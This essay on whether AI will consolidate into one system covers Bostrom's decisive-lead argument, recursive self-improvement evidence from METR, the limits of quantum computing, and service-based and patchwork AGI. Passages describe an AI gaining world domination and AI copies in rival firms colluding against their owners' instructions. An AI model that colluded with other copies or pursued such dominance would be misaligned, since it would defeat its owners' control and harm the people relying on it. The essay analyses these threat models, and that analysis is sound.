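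He also argues that mistakes accumulate as a model produces an answer piece by piece. If each step has a 1% chance of an error and no errors are corrected, the chance of completing 100 steps correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the system catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, the chance rises to about 90%. The proofs of 2026 have seriously weakened this argument, because they required very long chains of correct reasoning. They don't weaken his argument about physical work, where nothing as strict as a proof checker can test an action before it is taken.

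At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. He listed continuous learning, better long-term memory, learning from few examples, and better reasoning and planning as gaps. Reasoning has since improved more obviously than the others. He also thought that asking a good scientific question was harder than answering one, and that distinction has held up well. Ten months later, models were proving conjectures that people had posed long before, but Newsroom America reported that models had failed to design a useful test of AI.

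Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, was more optimistic at the same meeting and thought models might be able to do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. At OpenAI in October, agents completed only 25% of tasks that involved writing software to run models for users, according to TechRadar. By that measure, his forecast was too early, though the models had improved a lot.

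The case that steady improvement is enough rests on three trends that multiply together. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues estimate that each year developers get about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spend 2.5 times as much on it, and need only a third as much of it to reach a given result. Together these multiply effective computing by 11.25 a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), which they round down to tenfold, or a thousandfold in three years. They attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small changes rather than rare breakthroughs. But they accept that current methods could reach their limits by the end of the decade, and that each further gain in ability might need far more computing than the last.

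Small improvements have taken AI much further than most researchers expected in 2025, at least on intellectual tasks with checkable answers. There is less evidence that such improvements will produce good judgement, continuous learning or physical skill. Anyone who forecasts that AI will stay divided until a great breakthrough should say which ability the breakthrough would supply, because some abilities that seemed to need one have arrived gradually.

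### Bostrom's argument from a decisive lead

A model with all the missing abilities would be a single system in the sense that one model would do everything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explains how the first such system might also lead to a singleton.

He begins with how long AI would take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If the transition takes two weeks, the leader completes it long before the rival begins. If it takes two years, the rival starts when the leader is a quarter of the way through, and has time to copy, buy or steal what the leader has learned.

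The lead could also widen during a fast transition, because the leader's AI would do the research that improved it. The leader might then gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority in technology and other resources to dominate the world. It could make its position permanent by stopping rival projects. Bostrom does not think every leader would do this. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945 and did not use them to establish a world government. But he argues that an AI might lack the doubts, internal divisions and moral limits that restrain human leaders.

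Bostrom considers a world with several powers more likely if the transition is slow. A singleton doesn't have to be an AI, since a world government that could prevent challenges to its own authority would also qualify.

### Growth in one project or across the economy

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this transition on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that one project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. Human brains are similar in design to chimpanzee brains, yet humans are vastly more powerful, so he argued that a modest improvement in a mind's design might have enormous effects. An AI that could improve its own design would also get better at making the next improvement. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each splitting atom causes slightly fewer than one other to split on average, but grows explosively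 if it causes slightly more than one to split.

Hanson expected growth to be spread across the economy. He thought a capable mind depends on many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which no single project could produce as well as the rest of the world together. A company with a better planning program would gain more by selling it and buying other companies' vision programs than by trying to invent everything itself. He also expected growth to speed up enormously, as it had with farming and again with industry. But many people took part in those changes, because methods spread and the people who had them traded with others.

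Later developments have supported parts of both arguments. General-purpose models use one basic design for many tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's view of AI as a collection of separately built tools. But building these models required enormous amounts of human writing, chips from outside suppliers and billions of dollars in investment. Several companies built them at about the same time, as Hanson's view would suggest.

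The strongest recent evidence for Yudkowsky's side comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's research, which The Indian Express summarises in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. People still control the research and mostly use AI as an assistant.

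METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. This makes the finding harder for outsiders to check. It also bears on Hanson's argument, since methods spread more slowly if companies can keep them secret.

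### Four routes beyond AGI

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI might go from AGI to superintelligence, by which they mean a system more capable than large organisations of people. Developers might scale AGI up, find a new type of AI, combine many agents into a collective, or let AI improve AI in a repeating cycle. All four could happen at once, and each would have different consequences for whether AI stays divided.

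Scaling favours organisations that can pay for enormous amounts of computing, so it could leave the world with few suppliers, though several rich companies or states could still afford it. A new type of AI could give its inventor a sudden advantage, which would last only until others discovered or copied the idea. A collective of agents, as in patchwork AGI, could be more capable than any of its members without having a single model or owner.

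Recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is the route that most resembles Bostrom's argument. It could lead to hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as AI gets better. Taken literally, the mathematics leads to infinite ability in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues note that real systems usually hit limits well before that point, and growth then slows.

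They also expect today's level of AI thinking to become a cheap commodity. If the cost falls fourfold each year, work that needs $1 billion of computing would cost about $250,000 after six years. They think this would probably make suppliers interchangeable, as happened with many factory goods. Customers who could easily switch suppliers would have little reason to let one run everything. The exception is work that needs the most capable model, such as defending a network against an attacker who has such a model.

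### Rival developers and many copies

The leading developers have remained close in capability. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led a widely used index in November 2026 only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, it tied with its rivals at 62. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in April DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was three to six months behind the leaders. If one of these companies reached AGI next year, others might well follow within months.

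But public scores may hide a larger lead. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when the data include models it has not released. Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. A rival can't tell how far behind it is by testing only the products Anthropic sells.

Even if every rival disappeared, a single AGI model might still run as many separate systems. Suppose two companies are suing each other over a contract, and their law firms use copies of the same model. One copy looks for weaknesses in the contract while the other defends it. If the copies shared all their information, both firms would have to stop using them. A supplier that wants customers with opposing interests therefore has good reason to keep the copies separate.

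The separation could fail if training gave every copy the same goal, that goal was stronger than the owners' instructions, and the copies had some way to coordinate. Copies in rival firms might then cooperate against the firms' wishes, forming one connected system that no customer had agreed to. Greater intelligence alone would not have this effect, just as a more capable lawyer can still work for either side.

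### When a lead would grow

Whether a leading developer pulls away depends partly on whether its AI speeds up its research and how much its rivals can copy. Suppose the leader's AI starts at a level of 2 and the follower's at 1.

| Assumption | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Both levels double every year | 4 and 2 | 8 and 4 |
| Each level grows by 50% a year for every unit it has reached | 4 and 1.5 | 12 and 2.6 |
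| Both levels double every year, then the follower copies enough to close half the gap | 4 and 3 | 8 and 7 |

The leader stays twice as good in the first case, becomes more than four times as good in the second, and is almost level with its rival in the third. A runaway lead requires something like the second case. Better AI must speed up its own developer's research, later discoveries must not get too hard too quickly, and rivals must not be able to copy those discoveries.

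The first of these conditions has some experimental support. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This was one short task, so it doesn't show how much a newer model speeds up a whole research programme.

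Parts of research that AI doesn't speed up could still limit a lead. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's rate of progress had risen only 1.9-fold. The staff may have overestimated the benefit, but both figures could be right if AI sped up only part of the work. Suppose 52% of the time needed for an advance is spent on tasks that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the rest on waiting for experiments to run. The total time then falls to 0.48 + 0.52/12 ≈ 0.52 of what it was, so progress is about 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, progress would be only about 2.1 times as fast.

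To go much faster, the company would also have to shorten the experiments or skip some. According to The Indian Express, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

Rivals can copy an advance by hiring the developer's researchers, reading published papers or training their own models on the answers its model gives. The developer can make copying harder by keeping its best model for internal use, but then it gives up sales that could pay for more computing. Rivals also have their own AI researchers. If AI makes every leading company's research twice as fast, the leader may gain no time on its rivals.

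A developer that stays six months behind the leader can still fall further behind in what its AI can do if progress speeds up. If time horizons double every seven months, the follower's horizon is 55% as long as the leader's. If they double every 3.6 months, it is 31% as long. This gap would matter most in a conflict or a race to control a market.

Governments and agreements can also end a lead. Anthropic had to withdraw its two best models in June 2026, and later that year Amodei called for all the leading laboratories to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. A slowdown would let followers catch up if it covered only the leaders, but could preserve the existing gaps if it covered everyone.

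To create a singleton, a developer would also have to turn its technical lead into control over people who already have power. It might persuade governments to depend on it, buy its rivals, or disable their computers. A large enough lead could make any of these possible, but a state could seize the developer's data centres or cut off its electricity before the lead grew that large.

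## Whether quantum computing could produce a single general AI

Some people expect quantum computing, rather than AGI research itself, to unify AI. They usually argue that a quantum computer tries every possible answer at once and could therefore power a far more general intelligence than ordinary chips can. In the version that Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reports from an analysis of expert predictions, quantum computers could give AI much more processing capacity because they calculate in parallel, while ordinary computers must calculate in sequence. This contrast is misleading about quantum computers, and it is wrong about ordinary ones, since the graphics chips that train AI already do thousands of calculations at the same time.

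### Why trying everything at once is not enough

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. Each possible reading of the qubits has a number called its amplitude. Two qubits have four possible readings, and so four amplitudes, while 40 qubits have about a trillion. A single operation can change all the amplitudes together, which is the source of the idea that a quantum computer tries every possibility at once.

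But measuring the qubits gives only one reading and destroys the superposition. The chance of a particular reading is the square of its amplitude. If 40 qubits represent a trillion candidate answers with equal amplitudes, a measurement picks one of them at random, which an ordinary computer can also do.

A quantum computer is useful because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can be negative and can cancel. The programmer has to find operations that cancel the amplitudes of wrong answers and build up the amplitude of the right one before anyone measures. Lov Grover's search algorithm, published in 1996, does this for a search in which the only way to find the right item is to test candidates. Suppose a prize is in one of four boxes:

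| Box | Starting amplitude | After the test | After the averaging step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| B | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| C (prize) | ½ | −½ | 1 |
| D | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The test flips the sign of the prize's amplitude. The averaging step then subtracts each amplitude from twice the average. The average is ¼, so the amplitude of each wrong box becomes ½ − ½ = 0 and that of the right box becomes ½ + ½ = 1. A measurement finds the prize with certainty after one use of the test, whereas someone opening boxes one at a time might have to open three to locate it.

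### How large the known speed-ups are

With more items, Grover's method has to repeat the two steps about (π/4)√N times, where N is the number of items. An ordinary search needs about N/2 tests on average. The speed-up is quadratic, so searching a hundred times as many items takes only ten times as many repetitions. Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1997 that no exponentially faster method exists for this kind of search.

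Quantum computers offer a much larger speed-up for factoring. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm finds the prime factors of large numbers exponentially faster than the best known method for ordinary computers. It works by finding the length of a repeating pattern. For example, dividing the powers of 2 by 15 leaves remainders of 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, repeating every four steps. Half of four is two, and 2² = 4. The numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number with hundreds of digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to follow, but a quantum computer can make the amplitudes cancel for every wrong length.

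The theorist Scott Aaronson has spent years correcting the idea that parallelism alone explains such results. In *Quantum computing motte-and-baileys*, he points out that a programmer who treats factoring as a general optimisation problem throws this pattern away, and can at best speed up trial division with Grover's method. For a 2,048-bit number, the size used in a common form of encryption, that would take about 10¹⁵⁴ steps. Shor's method would need 1,399 error-corrected qubits and about 700 million of the demanding operations known as Toffoli gates, according to Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*. The same quantum computer could run either program, so the difference comes from using the pattern.

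Quantum computers can also run some simulations of physics and chemistry exponentially faster than the best known classical methods. The number of amplitudes needed to describe a set of interacting particles can double with each particle added, so 50 particles may need about 10¹⁵ amplitudes. A quantum computer can represent those particles with about 50 qubits. Google Research's *Accelerating the magic cycle of research breakthroughs and real-world applications* describes a calculation related to magnetic resonance that Google's Willow chip ran 13,000 times faster than the best classical algorithm on a supercomputer. For both factoring and simulation, the comparison is only with the best known classical methods, because nobody has proved that a fast one is impossible.

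### A search of a trillion items

A quadratic speed-up can be too small to make up for slow hardware. Suppose a quantum computer does 1,000 error-corrected search steps a second and an ordinary processor checks a billion items a second.

| Machine | 10¹² items | 10¹⁸ items |
|---|---|---|
| One quantum computer | 785 seconds | 9 days |
| A thousand quantum computers | 25 seconds | 7 hours |
| One ordinary processor | 500 seconds | 16 years |
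| A thousand ordinary processors | 0.5 seconds | 6 days |

For a trillion items, Grover's method needs about 785,000 steps, or 785 seconds, and the ordinary processor finishes sooner on average. The quantum computer becomes faster at about 2.5 trillion items. But ordinary processors gain more from splitting the search. A thousand of them finish a thousand times faster than one, while a thousand quantum computers finish only about 32 times faster than one, because Grover's method saves less on the smaller list that each computer searches.

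Grover's method doesn't offer a shortcut to general intelligence either. Even with it, searching every possible setting of a model's parameters for one that makes it an AGI would take too many steps to be practical. A one-gigabyte model has eight billion bits, so it has 2 to the power of eight billion possible settings. Grover's method would reduce the search to about 2 to the power of four billion steps, a number with 1.2 billion digits. Ordinary training doesn't need such a search. A Grover search would also need a quick test that recognises an AGI, and The Next Web noted in 2022 that there was no agreed measure of one.

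### Loading data, reading answers and flat landscapes

Researchers have designed quantum algorithms specifically for learning from data. Many of them build on HHL, which Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd invented in 2008 to solve systems of linear equations. Such a system has the form Ax = b, where A is a table of known numbers, b is a list of known results and x is the list of unknowns. Fitting a line to data and sorting examples into two classes can both come down to this calculation. With n equations, simply reading A can take an ordinary computer n² steps, while HHL's running time grows roughly as:

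log(n) × κ × s/ε

Here κ measures how much small errors in the data can distort the answer, s is the number of non-zero entries in each row of A, and ε is the error the user will accept.

Aaronson's *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms* explains why the speed-up in this formula is more limited than it seems. For a billion equations, log₂(n) is only about 30, but the quantum computer needs the billion entries of b in superposition. If loading them takes a billion steps, the exponential speed-up is lost before the algorithm starts. The speed-up also disappears if κ grows in proportion to n, or if every row of A is full of nonzero entries. At the end, the billion unknowns are amplitudes in about 30 qubits, and a measurement reveals only a little about them. Learning one particular unknown generally takes about a billion repetitions.

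HHL therefore suits problems where a short formula can generate the data and one summary of the answer is enough. Aaronson's best example is a calculation of how radio waves scatter off a smooth object. HHL is a poor fit for hospital records, because no short formula generates them and a doctor wants the result for a particular patient.

A quantum memory that reads many stored values in superposition could in theory speed up loading data. But it would need a lot of ordinary hardware to control it and correct its errors, and Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* that this hardware could often solve the original problem directly.

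Even after a quantum algorithm has loaded its data, an ordinary algorithm may do nearly as well. Aaronson discusses a quantum method for deciding which of two groups a new example belongs to. Its running time grows as 1/ε, where ε is the error. He shows that when the data are uniform enough to load easily, random sampling on an ordinary computer takes a time that grows as 1/ε². For an error of 1%, the difference is a factor of about 100, which faster ordinary hardware could easily make up.

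A quantum algorithm for recommending products from customers' past choices once seemed to offer one of the most promising exponential speed-ups. In 2018, Ewin Tang removed that speed-up by showing that an ordinary program could do nearly as well if it could pick entries from the data with probabilities proportional to their squares, much as a quantum measurement does. Tang (2019) also warns, in *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, that preparing the quantum input may take so long that the quantum algorithm is no faster than a classical one.

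*Revisiting dequantization and quantum advantage in learning tasks* (2021) raises a fair objection to such comparisons. It proves that this kind of access to data can be exponentially more powerful than receiving a quantum state, so Tang's approach may give the ordinary computer too much help. The objection is strongest when the data come from a quantum experiment. It matters less for sales or medical records, which ordinary computers already store and can index for sampling.

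A different approach is to train a quantum circuit much as developers train a neural network, by adjusting its settings to reduce its error. In many such circuits, changing any setting barely changes the error, so the training program has little information about which adjustments would help. Researchers call this a barren plateau, and Grigoryan (2026), in *Quantum machine learning*, teaches students to recognise when it makes this kind of training useless. Suppose the typical slope, meaning how much the error changes with a small change in a setting, halves with every two qubits added. At 60 qubits, it would be about a billionth of its original size. The program would have to average about 10¹⁸ runs to distinguish such a small slope from random variation between measurements, and at a million runs a second that would take over 30,000 years. Circuits with more structure can avoid the plateau,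 but some of them are also easier for ordinary computers to simulate.

### The best evidence for an advantage in learning

Zhao and colleagues' April 2026 paper is the strongest answer so far to the loading problem. They prove that a small quantum computer can do some learning tasks that would require exponentially more memory on an ordinary computer. Their method, quantum oracle sketching, uses each piece of data to change the qubits slightly, then discards that data.

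Suppose a quantum algorithm needs to flip the signs of the amplitudes of certain items, as in the test for the prize, and there are 1,000 items. If the computer receives 100,000 random examples, each item appears about 100 times. Each time an item that needs flipping appears, the computer rotates its amplitude by 1.8 degrees. After about 100 appearances, the rotations add up to roughly 180 degrees, which flips the sign.

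The number of examples needed rises steeply if the algorithm uses the data repeatedly. To use the data Q times with a total error of ε, oracle sketching needs about NQ²/ε examples. Grover's search runs its test about √N times, so searching a list this way would take more than N² examples, far more than reading the whole list would. Oracle sketching is useful for algorithms that need the data only a few times.

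Zhao and colleagues applied their analysis to film reviews and to measurements of gene activity in single cells. They estimate that a quantum computer with fewer than 60 error-corrected qubits could match the accuracy of ordinary methods that use 10,000 to a million times as many units of memory. They calculated this from the algorithm's guarantees and did not run the algorithm on a quantum computer. They left comparisons with methods tailored to each dataset for future work.

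The saving is in memory, and Zhao and colleagues accept that an ordinary computer with enough memory may be faster. A trillion numbers take up about four terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A quantum computer that processed 1,000 examples a second would need more than 30 years to receive a trillion of them. The advantage is more convincing when the data are too large to store or keep changing. According to Rambler's *Доказаны преимущества квантовых компьютеров в системах ИИ*, Vedran Dunjko of Leiden University suggested the Large Hadron Collider, which discards most of its data, as a possible use, but warned that many AI tasks would not move to quantum computers. GTTP's *quantum advantage on classical data real progress real caveats* notes that the result covers two older statistical methods, support vector machines and principal component analysis, but not deep learning or language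 models.

Other experiments in 2026 used real quantum hardware. In one, nine interacting atomic spins forecast temperatures better than classical networks with thousands of nodes, according to Chip.pl's *Mikroskopijny układ kwantowy rozkłada na łopatki klasycznych gigantów* (2026). In another, researchers at University College London used a quantum computer to find stable statistical patterns in data about fluids and trained an ordinary AI model with them. The model was about 20% more accurate than one without the patterns and needed hundreds of times less memory, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Meets Quantum Computing and the Predictions Get Scary Accurate* (2026). Both results are promising for forecasting, but the classical networks in the first experiment were tiny by the standards of modern AI, and neither system does more than one kind of job.

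### Error-corrected machines in 2026

Heat, vibration and stray signals easily disturb qubits. Engineers therefore spread the information of one logical qubit over many physical ones and check them repeatedly for errors. Adding physical qubits also adds places where errors can occur, so this helps only if each part's error rate, p, is below a threshold, pₜₕ. The logical error rate is then roughly proportional to:

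(p/pₜₕ)^((d+1)/2)

The code distance, d, increases with the number of physical qubits. If the physical error rate is a twelfth of the threshold, raising d from 3 to 5 or from 5 to 7 makes logical errors 12 times rarer.

That is about what Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, using Helios, Quantinuum's 98-qubit machine. Errors per million rounds of checking fell from 550 at distance 3 to 38 at distance 5 and about 5 at distance 7. The last figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be twice as high. The rate for Google's Willow in comparable tests was 772 per million, according to Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'*.

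These tests measured only how well a logical qubit stores information. According to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026), operations on a pair of logical qubits failed about 70 times per million, and Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech cautioned that error rates might not stay low during more complex work.

In July, IBM and the University of Chicago announced a calculation on 70 logical qubits with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, another demanding type of operation (IBM, 2026). It took about 15 minutes and was impractical for leading classical methods. But its only purpose was to produce samples from a pattern chosen to be hard to simulate, and the team had to discard runs in which it detected errors. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) reports a guaranteed fidelity of only 0.349, on a scale where 1 means a perfect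 quantum state.

Proctor and colleagues measured how far quantum computers are from useful work. Using physical qubits directly, Helios could run programs of about 1,500 standard operations, and Willow could run programs of 216. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would take about 250 million operations. In a simple error-corrected test, Helios could run only 40 operations on four logical qubits, at 4.9 operations a second. At that speed, the 785,000 steps of the trillion-item search would take almost two days even if each step were a single operation, and each would need many.

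If physical-qubit machines kept improving at their past rate, they would not solve useful problems until 2050 to 2070. Error correction could shorten the wait considerably. Quantinuum projects that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical ones with an error rate of one in a trillion, and it plans to have a fully error-corrected machine by 2029. The US Department of Energy wants 100 logical qubits running 100,000 hard operations by late 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026). That is more than 200 times as many operations as in IBM's July experiment, but far fewer than factoring requires.

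### General models are already helping quantum research

So far, AI has helped quantum computing more than the reverse. In November 2026, Google announced that teams of agents based on its general-purpose Gemini 4 had found more efficient versions of several quantum programs. The agents proved in Lean that their programs were correct. They cut the estimated computation needed to simulate nuclear fusion 11.8-fold and the number of logical qubits from 5,650 to 4,338, according to CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs*, but the simulation is still too large for the first error-corrected machines.

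Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 reduced both qubits and Toffoli gates in seven of eight standard quantum routines, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. The largest saving, more than 9,100-fold in qubits multiplied by gates, was in part of an optimisation method called decoded quantum interferometry. A much-quoted 17-fold reduction for code-breaking is less impressive than it sounds. According to Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready*, it compares the new design with one that used very few qubits, and other earlier designs already needed fewer gates but many more qubits.

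AI also helps to run the hardware. Software called a decoder must work out from the checks which errors have occurred, quickly enough for the computer to correct them. According to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026), a neural-network decoder cut error rates by up to 17 times and ran thousands of times faster than existing decoders. On Helios, neural networks were fast enough for live use but somewhat less accurate than the best slow decoder. Each increase in code distance reduced errors seven- or eightfold with neural networks and twelvefold with the slow decoder.

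AI has also helped find the limits of quantum computing. In November, a team at the start-up Physical Superintelligence used Claude Fable 5.2 to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the proof, 72news.ru (2026) reports. Roughly, the result means that for yes/no questions about a long random string of bits, an ordinary algorithm can get close to a quantum algorithm's answer on most strings without reading vastly more bits. Aaronson said this rules out one already unlikely route to quantum speed-ups but does not affect structured problems, such as factoring.

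*No Exponential Quantum Advantage for Decoded Quantum Interferometry with Local Quantum Decoders* (2026), by JPMorgan Chase researchers, reports another negative result. It concerns the same optimisation method that Claude modified to run with far fewer resources, and shows that one version lacks the hoped-for exponential advantage. GPT-6 Sol contributed to the result by identifying the key mathematical connection.

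### The idea that the brain is a quantum computer

A separate argument for quantum AI, suggested in The Next Web's 2022 article, is that biological brains may be quantum systems, in which case an ordinary binary computer would struggle to produce real intelligence. Everything made of atoms obeys quantum physics, including an ordinary computer chip, so the argument needs the stronger claim that the brain keeps superpositions intact long enough to think with them. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that it does so in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

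Most physicists doubt that the brain relies on quantum computation, because it is warm and wet. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in the brain would last less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others dispute his assumptions. Even if they are right, standard quantum computers can solve only problems that an ordinary computer could also solve with enough time and memory, so Penrose's argument requires physics beyond current quantum theory. Ordinary chips ran the models that proved famous conjectures in 2026, so difficult reasoning evidently doesn't need qubits.

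### Breadth and connection

A quantum speed-up could make a model more general only if it sped up something that limits the model's range. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying huge tables of numbers, and nobody has shown that a quantum computer can do the whole job faster. Good judgement and lasting memory don't look like problems with a hidden repeating pattern either. Better simulations might eventually lead to cheaper chips, which would let developers train larger models, but rival developers could all buy those chips.

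A quantum computer is more likely to become another specialised system that general models use. A chemist might ask a general model for a better fertiliser catalyst, and the model could send one difficult simulation to a quantum computer and do everything else on ordinary chips.

Faster calculation wouldn't connect separate institutions either. A quantum computer at the hospital treating the unconscious woman still couldn't find her antibiotic reaction in a record it couldn't access. Oracle sketching discards each piece of data after use, which might reassure some data owners, but they would still need legal permission to send it. Shor's algorithm is the known speed-up with the most direct effect on other people's data, because it could break much of the encryption that protects records sent between organisations. A hospital that feared this would have good reason to share less until it had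 replaced its encryption.

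## How separate AI systems can be linked, and what is lost in the linking

Developers can connect separate AI systems without AGI or a quantum computer, by having one system send part of a job to another. Some researchers think that enough of these connections could add up to general intelligence, even if no single model had it. But a message between two systems usually contains only part of the sender's information, and a mistake by one system can spoil all the work that depends on it.

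### General intelligence as a collection of services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the fullest early version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), advanced AI is a growing collection of services. Each does a limited task, such as translating a document, with limited time and computing power.

The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new services. If a port wants software that predicts when ships will arrive and nothing suitable exists, a development service could train a model on past arrivals or combine existing weather and traffic services, then test the result and add it to the collection. If the collection can do this for any task people want done, it has general ability, even though each part does only one job.

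AI research also consists of tasks, so AI services could speed up AI's own improvement. Drexler expected this to happen across many separate systems, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined one agent rewriting itself. Drexler thought self-modifying agents would become easier to build but less useful, because the services would already provide what those agents could offer.

Drexler revisited the model in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had expected a specialised system behind each service, but a single language model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated than a set of services, and thought general agents might be easier to achieve than he had believed. But developers were still adapting general models to particular jobs, and he still saw no persuasive reason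 to prefer one powerful agent. Microsoft's family of specialised models, all tuned from one general model, fits his revised view well.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out the main objections in *Comments on CAIS* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people in many difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that a collection of services could compete with a unified agent in the long run, partly because many tasks don't divide cleanly. For example, to write his critique he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's view in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would understand the idea while another wrote the essay.

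Developers can also train a unified system end to end, which means adjusting all its parts together to improve the final result. An interpreter, for example, might be made of two services, one that turns speech into text and one that translates the text. If a speaker says "great" sarcastically, the first service passes on the word without the tone, and the second can't recover it. A single model trained to translate speech directly into speech can learn to use the tone. Ngo argued that designers aren't clever enough to choose the best divisions and connections by hand. He added that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so it would be more efficient to build those abilities once than in every service.

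Drexler replied that general ability covers many tasks with different inputs and results, so training a system end to end on one of them doesn't produce the rest. This reply is weaker now that developers train a single language model on an enormous range of tasks. Yet companies still divide large jobs among agents, as Microsoft does in MDASH. Which approach works better may change over time. A job that needs five services today might fit inside one model in two years, but by then developers will be combining services to do jobs that are out of reach today.

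Ngo also worried about the service that coordinates all the others. To combine services for any new task, this coordinator would need broad knowledge of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, which would make it much like the general agent that the services were supposed to replace. He expected Drexler to answer that the coordinator could consist of limited services. So far, developers often use a general-purpose model as the coordinator, which supports Ngo on this point.

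### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, develop a similar idea for today's AI agents. They work at Google DeepMind, and they argue that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents with complementary skills. Their example is a financial report on a company:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job and asks Agent B to collect information.
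2. Agent B searches for market news and the company's official filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
4. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

In the example, the group can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone. By late 2026, one general-purpose agent that can search and run code can do all five steps, so this is a weak example of an ability that only a group has. Tomašev and colleagues also noted that most models' time horizon on software tasks was below three hours, a limit the best public models have since far exceeded. As individual agents improve, fewer tasks require a group for its combined skills.

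Differences in access will last longer than differences in skill, because greater skill doesn't give an agent access to another company's database. A group of agents with different owners could therefore remain useful even if they all ran on the same excellent model.

Part of the economic argument for a patchwork is that the most capable models are expensive, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Tomašev and colleagues add that knowledge of what people need is spread across society. A dentist, a port operator and a law firm each know which tasks they would pay for, and many small suppliers may discover those needs faster than one central developer. On this view, AGI is a "state of affairs", an economy of agents in which people mainly direct and check the work.

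The cost of linking agents counts against this argument. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that groups of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as one agent doing an equivalent task. They use more because each agent needs its own copy of the same background information, and because agents send one another messages and summarise their work before handing it over. A group of specialists that uses five times as many tokens as one general agent saves money only if it costs less than a fifth as much per token. A slightly cheaper specialist is therefore not worth linking to unless it also does better work or has access that the general agent lacks.

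Tomašev and colleagues expect the spread of agents to depend on such costs. When businesses adopted electricity and computers, they first had to reorganise, and measured productivity suffered before it rose. The network will stay sparse if connecting an agent stays expensive, but it could grow very quickly if common standards make connecting almost free. A better orchestrator could also produce a sudden jump by finding combinations of existing agents that nobody had tried. People could be part of the network too, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the overall goals.

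A patchwork AGI might have no launch date and no single model to test, so Tomašev and colleagues propose signs to watch for. The main sign is a network routinely solving tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would track the hardest tasks the best groups can complete and how often new partnerships produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate, to find stable, busy clusters that might be turning into an "intelligence core". A sudden jump in problem-solving would be more significant if the group was also gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

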